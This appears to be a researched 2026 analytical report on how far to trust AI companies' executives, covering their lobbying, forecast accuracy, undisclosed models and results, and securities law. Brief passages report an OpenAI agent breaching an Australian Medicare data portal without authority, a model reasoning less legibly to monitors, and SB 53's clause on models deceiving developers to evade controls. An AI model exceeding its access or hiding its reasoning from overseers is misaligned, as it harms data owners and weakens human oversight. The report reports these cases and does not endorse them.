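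Anthropic's lobbying matches its leaders' speeches better than OpenAI's does, though its support for SB 1047 was lukewarm. It first asked for amendments, then told the governor that the revised bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. Lansing called this opposition, which seems too strong. However, the LessWrong post concluded in 2025 that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation that went beyond transparency.

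By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft proposal to block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In September, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies give outside evaluators the access Anthropic had promised them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar Massachusetts proposal, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic presumably favoured it, given what Amodei had just written.

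AI developers and their leading investors and executives also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). One of these groups, Leading the Future, has ties to OpenAI executives. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

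Anthropic gave $40 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action. The two sides opposed each other over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Earle reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, and that he lost. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, says in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He overlooks Anthropic's money, though its opponents have spent more.

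This record counts against the simplest version of the diversion argument. If executives were warning about powerful future models to distract lawmakers from present harms, they should have welcomed rules for powerful models. Most of their companies fought those rules as well. Kayser-Bril could reply that the executives wanted voluntary rules all along, and the 2023 events he describes are consistent with that. A simpler explanation is that most companies dislike regulation, whatever their chief executives believe about AI.

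The accusation that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals fits some of its proposals better than others. In August 2026 Amodei said that the company had supported policies that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). That is true of SB 53, which exempts small companies from its strictest duties. His September plan is easier to criticise, because if the leading companies all agreed to limit their pace, each might stay ahead of the rest.

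### Sincere and useful

A roofer who warns that your roof is about to leak stands to gain from the repair, but may also believe the warning and be right. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that executives' motives affect how far to trust them, but say that anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should examine the arguments about AI itself. That is good advice for people who can judge technical arguments about superintelligence, but most people can't, so they still have to decide whom to believe.

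Money can also affect which sincere people become famous. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Someone who expects only the destruction is unlikely to start an AI company, but someone who also expects great companies can attract both frightened researchers and ambitious investors. So the best-known warnings could all be honest and still be well known partly because they suit a business.

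Amodei has said that honesty about risk may be good for Anthropic. In his August post, which Willison (2026) reproduces in part, he denied that executives' warnings were the main cause of public hostility, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Some people had urged Anthropic to run a cheerful advertising campaign, but he thought nobody would believe it. He wrote that honesty was right in itself and, as a way of winning trust, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring the risks. If he is right, his frankness harms Anthropic less than it seems to, so it is weaker evidence that he believes what he says.

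Reassuring statements deserve the same suspicion. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, told Axios that he didn't believe the gloom about jobs and that people who build AI are so close to it that they "lose perspective". Pincus is an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. David Solomon, who runs Goldman Sachs, made a similar case about jobs in the New York Times in May 2026, and in November his bank helped sell Anthropic's shares. Solomon had argued this since at least late 2025 and cited evidence, so he may be right, but he isn't a neutral observer.

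Reassurance can also be strategic. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that the sudden push into AI by companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Altman's change of mind about jobs deserves as much scrutiny as his original warning. Anyone who dismissed the warning as hype because OpenAI needed investors has the same reason to doubt the retraction, which came when OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. The employment figures are better evidence than either statement. By mid-2026 they showed some job losses, but nothing like the collapse he had feared.

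## How accurate have executives' forecasts been?

AI executives' forecasts that can be checked have usually been too early, though several were off by only months. Forecasters with no company to promote have sometimes been further off, by predicting progress too late. Neither record helps much in judging the forecasts that matter most, such as when AGI will arrive, because those are not yet due or have no agreed test.

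### What makes a forecast gradable

A listener needs a date, a measure and a probability to grade a forecast, and most executives leave out at least one. Altman said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can show that he was wrong, because he didn't name a test that AI would have to pass for his claim to be true.

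Two forecasts from 2025 about how long AI could work on its own show that a forecast is easier to grade when it gives a measurable length of time. Both appear in a list by jessicata, a LessWrong writer who collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026.

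METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. By spring 2026 that length was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so Schrittwieser's forecast came true slightly early. It might look less accurate to an employer who needs work done properly more than half the time. No test could confirm Suleyman's forecast that the horizon would become infinite.

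Probabilities matter because a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence should count against a forecaster more than one made with 60%. The Brier score measures the error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

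Suppose a chief executive says every year that there is a 90% chance of a breakthrough next year, and it comes in the sixth year. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the five misses score 0.81 each and the hit scores 0.01, for an average of 0.68. A colleague who said 20% every year would average 0.14, despite scoring worse in the year the breakthrough came. People would probably still credit the chief executive with predicting it.

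Collections of failed predictions aren't fair samples of forecasts. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, only one was plainly correct. It came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, who predicted that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks. Eight of the others expected too much of AI. But jessicata warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

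### Forecasts that have come due

The table shows grades for seven forecasts by AI companies or the people who run them. These forecasts are well known, so the share that came true isn't an estimate of how often executives are right. The wording of Musk's, Zuckerberg's and OpenAI's forecasts comes from jessicata's quotations.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
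| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half right, and early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong when due |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writing most of the code for Meta's work on its internal coding agents | 12 to 18 months later | Probably right, judging by other companies |
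| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights "likely" | End of 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Too cautious |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |

Amodei's forecast about code has attracted the most argument. He made it on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" that week, captioning his photograph with the claim that AI would be writing all code in a year. Amodei gave a date and a number but didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code,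 and the accuracy of his forecast depends on both.

The most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase). Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, based this partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. It thought the share might be nearer 90% with throwaway scripts included, but few people would count those. Redwood took Amodei to have implied about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which gives him a Brier score of 0.42 on this reading.

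Amodei didn't concede that his forecast had been wrong. In the autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it held for many teams but not uniformly. Redwood was more troubled by this than by the forecast itself, and advised readers not to trust his off-the-cuff remarks much unless something more official and precise backed them up.

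In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). The measured figure Anthropic later published was "more than 80%" of merged code in May 2026. According to a footnote, the higher estimates from the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code. The measured figure is also conservative, according to the footnote, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes files that no human wrote either. The true share may therefore have reached 90% by May. If so, the forecast was about eight months late at Anthropic, where it had one of the best chances of coming true.

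Elsewhere the change has been slower. Google's share of AI-generated new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The best evidence for programmers in general is JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, counts proposed changes instead of lines of code. Agents started more than 40% of these changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). A year after the deadline, the industry was well short of 90% on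 either measure.

The survey may understate AI's share of all new code, because it averages over developers, and those who rely on agents probably produce more lines. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to mock it, but by March 2026 it thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines (*Claim Chowder*, 2026). It still called the forecast facile, because much of that code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

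In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his forecast had come true "at least at some places". But he called 90% of the lines of code "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly heard him say that 90% of engineers would be unnecessary. Patel had just pointed out that compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, already write all the lines of software in one sense, so a share of lines needn't match a gain in productivity.

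Amodei has a point about his critics, since he said in 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. But he had predicted 90% of "the code", not 90% of the lines, and he was answering a question about jobs. Jessicata marked the forecast false partly because a count of lines isn't the relevant measure. If forecasters can choose the easiest reading afterwards, success on that reading is weak evidence that they forecast well. Redwood still praised Amodei for making a prediction that could fail, and executives will stop giving dates and numbers if critics only punish them for doing so.

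Altman was vaguer about agents. In *Reflections*, he wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did start doing paid work in 2025, especially in programming, but it is less clear whether they materially changed output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared early adopters with firms that had not adopted yet. Agents made coding more productive, but the gain didn't fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced or to employment. People still had to review the code, reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

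Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck, though its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's and GitHub's figures together suggest that, at least for software, Altman was right about the direction of change but expected it to reach the scale he described about a year too soon. However, he said only that it "may" happen, so he could have claimed to be right whatever the outcome.

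Altman's forecast about science was more accurate. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out novel insights. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. "Novel insights" is loose enough that a minor result might have counted, but this proof counts on any reasonable reading.

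The proof also came more than a year earlier than OpenAI's own forecast implied, even though the company had reason to excite investors. OpenAI had expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Altman had been too sceptical before. According to Fortune, he said that a decade earlier he and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves.

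Musk's record is the worst of the four men in the table. He first forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which Jessicata graded as mostly false. The forecast scores 0.36 if "probably" meant 60% and 0.81 if it meant 90%, so a listener should ask for the probability. In 2025 he extended the deadline to 2026, saying of superintelligence, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." He defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human at anything".

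AI is now better than any person at some things, but that definition requires it to be better at everything. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue, and not all such gaps have closed since. Unless AI meets the definition in the last weeks of December, Musk's "for sure" forecast will score close to 1.

### Forecasters outside the companies

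A financial stake can't explain every bad forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 whose answers became known.

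One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Treated as single forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

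The forecasters also underestimated AI on three standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

These forecasters were much too optimistic about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so they didn't doubt new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected the machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

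Individual forecasters couldn't beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend. Amodei also extended current trends when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the progress which had taken AI from barely coherent sentences in 2019 to useful programming would take it to the level of Nobel laureates in another two to four years.

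Bias, which pushes a person's forecasts in one direction, is different from error, which is how far they end up from the truth. People with no stake can be far off because they know too little or trust the recent past too much. Someone who ignored everyone with shares in an AI company in 2022, and followed the superforecasters instead, would have been badly prepared for 2025. The executives may still be biased, because someone who always says "soon" will look perceptive whenever progress is fast.

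Outsiders who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Most had heard of it through the X account or newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Most had limited experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. So they were hardly a neutral sample, though few had as much to gain as a chief executive.

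| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
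| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the tests. Some of the starting figures were out of date because OpenAI's o3 model had raised several scores before many people answered. The median was furthest off on the hacking test, apparently because some people didn't extend the trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering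 50% each time.

The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder one-year forecasts for the tests than the rest did, but their forecasts were about as accurate.

A score can miss how close a forecast came on timing. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so the forecast scores a respectable 0.16, even though the event came in 2026, about fourteen years before the deadline. If the panel had spread its 60% evenly over the years to 2040, it would have given about 4% to 2026. Aidan McLau, in jessicata's list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem in 2025. That forecast scores a worse 0.36, although its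 date was less than a year out.

### From test scores to AGI dates

How much to rely on these records depends on what is being forecast. Test scores are the easiest to predict a year ahead, because the tests have fixed rules and the scores follow a trend that can be extended. But most of the tournament's experts got this kind of question wrong when forecasting three years ahead. Executives make surprisingly few public forecasts of test scores, though they should be better placed than anyone to make them.

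Forecasts of adoption have been both too high and too low. Amodei and Altman saw agents changing their own companies and expected the change to spread sooner than it did. But the enthusiasts in Epoch's survey guessed only about half of the companies' actual revenue at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

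Jobs are harder to forecast, because the forecaster has to be right about both the technology and how employers respond. Amodei told Patel that AI would first write 90% of the code, then all of it, then do 90% and eventually 100% of an engineer's present tasks, and that demand for engineers would fall by 90% only much later. He still expects that last step, but the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found comes near the beginning of his sequence. Altman has admitted that he was "pretty wrong" about the economy, as one would expect of a forecaster who skipped those steps.

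Executives' AGI forecasts have hardly any track record, because the dates Amodei, Altman and Hassabis gave in 2025 have yet to pass. A few years is a convenient timeframe, according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, because it is near enough to be tantalising but far enough away that most people will have forgotten the promise when it falls due.

Forecasts of AGI will also be hard to judge because people define it differently. Hassabis said in 2025 that one benchmark for AGI would be AI that could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, not just prove an existing conjecture. He thought this was three to five years away. The proof of November 2026 doesn't meet his test, because it proved an existing conjecture. To avoid such arguments, one question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters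 gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The researchers concluded that short-term accuracy was limited evidence about whose long-term judgement to trust. An executive's correct forecast about code is therefore little reason to trust their view on extinction, and the superforecasters' failure on the Olympiad doesn't refute their low estimates of extinction risk.

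Amodei's longer-range forecasts are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. In March 2025 he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. A year later he told Patel he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, a much safer prediction. Anthropic made the forecast with the earliest deadline, predicting in 2025 that AI matching Nobel laureates in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood doubted that the company would promptly admit it if no such system had appeared by then.

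## What do companies know that they do not tell the public?

Frontier companies know about models, results and incidents that the public hears of late or never. In 2026 they were using models that customers could buy only weeks or months later, if at all. They had also kept years of measurements of their own progress private. An OpenAI agent broke into a government's system, and that government didn't learn of it for three months. Nearly everything outsiders know about what the companies withhold comes from the companies themselves, so the known cases are a minimum.

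### Models that outsiders can't use

Companies test and use a model before they sell it, so some delay is unavoidable. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could see at least 33 days of that delay. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version had produced new results on ten problems that had been open for a decade or more, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find them would have cost a customer about $2,000. Astra went on sale in early September. The full delay was longer, because people had also used the model to prepare 249 pages of manuscripts before the announcement.

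OpenAI had shown off internal models before. In February it published an unreleased model's attempts at ten research-level problems, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that another internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It described the model as general-purpose, not built for mathematics, but didn't name it, so readers couldn't tell when they would be able to use it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has done the same with an unreleased research version of Claude.

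The largest release of this kind came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The month before, the same model had produced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of the problems. Companies often announce successes without giving the number of attempts, and a reader who saw only the 722 manuscripts could easily have assumed a much higher success rate.

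Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence about an unreleased model, because experts can check them without access to the model. Many of the October proofs also came in a form that a computer can check. But the proofs don't show how the model behaves when it writes code or controls a computer, and mathematicians can't ask the model their own questions. In September, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

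Anthropic revealed more about its unreleased models on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three in the company's charts, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic had already had the August model for at least three months and may never release it.

These cases suggest that insiders see new models one to several months before the public does. That lead is too short to explain why executives expect AGI so much earlier than the typical expert does, and experts have moved only slightly towards the executives' view as new models came out. The lead matters more for forecasts about the next year, especially when models are improving quickly.

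### Results that stay inside

The best recent example of an unpublished result is OpenAI's record of its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its loss. They give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A model that assigned every correct piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

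On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published these figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Two days later METR published an analysis of the record, which covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Perplexity therefore improved by roughly 2% a year before that month and 14% a year after it. One contributor, Tom Cunningham, had left OpenAI partly over its reluctance to publish.

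In November 2024, when commentators were asking whether AI progress was running into limits, Altman posted "there is no wall". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. If so, Altman was right about the models as a whole, but people who thought pretraining had stalled were also largely right, and only OpenAI had the figures to show it.

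Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart differently, as support for his view that pretraining had kept improving but was too dull to attract attention. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text was small. The measure also excludes everything a model learns after pretraining. Still, with access to the data, outsiders could have debated these points two years earlier.

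Anthropic published its own loss curve within a fortnight of OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling this "responding in kind". Daniel Kokotajlo had already thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did", and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to match OpenAI's disclosure. Rivalry seems to have helped get these figures published, though it usually keeps them secret.

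Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people generally overestimated the figure, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Anyone who did so would have underestimated how much the company had gained from better methods, and might have expected a chip shortage to slow it more than it would.

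The correction makes Anthropic look efficient. McCandlish said he thought the company trained models more efficiently than its rivals, though he acknowledged that he couldn't see their data. But he used the figures to argue for stricter regulation that might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which is harder to explain as salesmanship.

AI companies keep much private. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which grades the company on openness, gives OpenAI no credit for revealing where it gets new human-written training data. OpenAI also changed several of Astra's test scores within about a day of announcing the model, and some went up, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Such a correction may be proper, but outsiders who can't see the original test runs have to take the company's word for it.

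### Incidents that come out late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if nothing serious happened, three months is a long time for the owner of a health database not to know about a breach.

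In a delay like this, the company may have failed to notice promptly what its agent did, and may then have chosen to wait before telling anyone. Regulators can distinguish the monitoring failure from the choice only if they can see the company's internal records.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. A breach with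 minor effects, like the one in Australia, would probably not count.

SB 53's computing threshold leaves another gap. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. When lawmakers chose the original figure, they had to guess how much computing dangerous models would need, while the companies that could have told them kept that information secret.

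Even when a company reports an incident, the public may not see the report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential too, so the state may learn a good deal about unreleased models that the public doesn't know.

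### Why companies keep quiet

Companies have decent reasons for much of this secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a server could help criminals repeat the attack before anyone fixes the weakness. A company may hold back a model because it is still testing the safeguards, or because the model costs too much to run for millions of customers. Writing careful reports also takes time away from safety work.

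Trade secrets are harder to judge. Pachocki and McCandlish both acknowledged that publishing would help competitors, and it presumably did. But secrecy can also hide slow progress from investors, or fast progress from regulators. Liability is also hard to judge as a reason for silence, because a lawyer who advises saying nothing after an accident protects the company whether or not it was careless.

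A company's willingness to share information in confidence can help show why it keeps that information from the public. Fear of competitors is a reason not to publish a figure, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator or an outside evaluator who is bound to keep it secret. A company that won't disclose the figure even in confidence is more likely to be avoiding scrutiny. Secrecy about a breach is hardest to defend when the company hasn't told the victim, who needs the information most and is unlikely to be a competitor.

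### How private knowledge gets out

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and executives to testify under oath. When Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, OpenAI responded by publishing old emails. In one from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI had publicly promised openness when it launched a month earlier, so the email shows its leaders privately planning to depart from that promise.

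The case also produced sworn testimony. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's board in 2023, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed that he wrote it, but said most or all of its screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati. Someone who read only the memo might have assumed it was based on a wide inquiry. Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview because lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses can still be mistaken, and lawyers ask only about what matters to their case. This case was about who controlled OpenAI and what its founders had promised, so the testimony revealed far more about the executives than about the models.

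Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose more. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. The filing also showed that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%. Anthropic's leaders had little reason to volunteer those numbers in speeches.

The speeches were more informative about danger than the filings. Amodei has given odds that AI will destroy humanity and has estimated how soon a swarm of agents might take over the internet, but in the risk factors in its prospectus, Anthropic warns of catastrophe only in general terms. A general warning protects the company if something goes wrong and, unlike a specific one, does not invite questions about what the company knew.

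Outside evaluators could eventually tell the public more about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world currently "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It has also promised to let in outside evaluators from several organisations, whose job will include verifying its practices and reporting incidents. That would be a large improvement on a company assessing itself, provided the evaluators can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

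The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI has published internal figures, including how much its researchers use coding agents, and thinks such disclosure should eventually be compulsory. While disclosure is voluntary, companies can stop publishing a figure as soon as it becomes embarrassing.

AI companies already have to disclose some information, but often to a regulator rather than to the public. Safety researchers believe that Astra does less of its reasoning in text that people can read, which would make it harder to monitor. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that developers report on this to the EU's AI Office under the EU code of practice. European officials may therefore be able to settle whether Astra does reason this way, which outside researchers are still debating.

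### When a misleading statement is illegal

American securities law bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The main rule, 10b-5, covers private companies like OpenAI as well as listed ones, and it requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company intended to mislead. Anthropic has faced the risk of such lawsuits since its listing.

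These laws are much weaker against the statements AI executives are best known for. Courts dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no sensible investor would rely on it. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that JPMorgan Chase's boasts about its integrity and risk management were puffery, partly because almost every bank said the same. Courts would probably also treat it as puffery if an executive called a company the most responsible in the industry or said its next model would change the world.

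Forecasts and opinions get some protection as well. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in offering documents isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still be unlawful if the speaker doesn't believe it, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. So an executive who predicted AGI by 2027 while privately expecting it in 2040 could be liable, but a plaintiff would need evidence of the private belief, such as an email. Executives who have persuaded themselves that their forecast is right face little risk under this rule.

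Silence is usually legal. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Macquarie* (2024) that a company doesn't break SEC rule 10b-5(b) just by saying nothing, though it may by telling a half-truth. So it is normally legal for a company to keep a powerful model secret, but not to tell investors that it has no such model.

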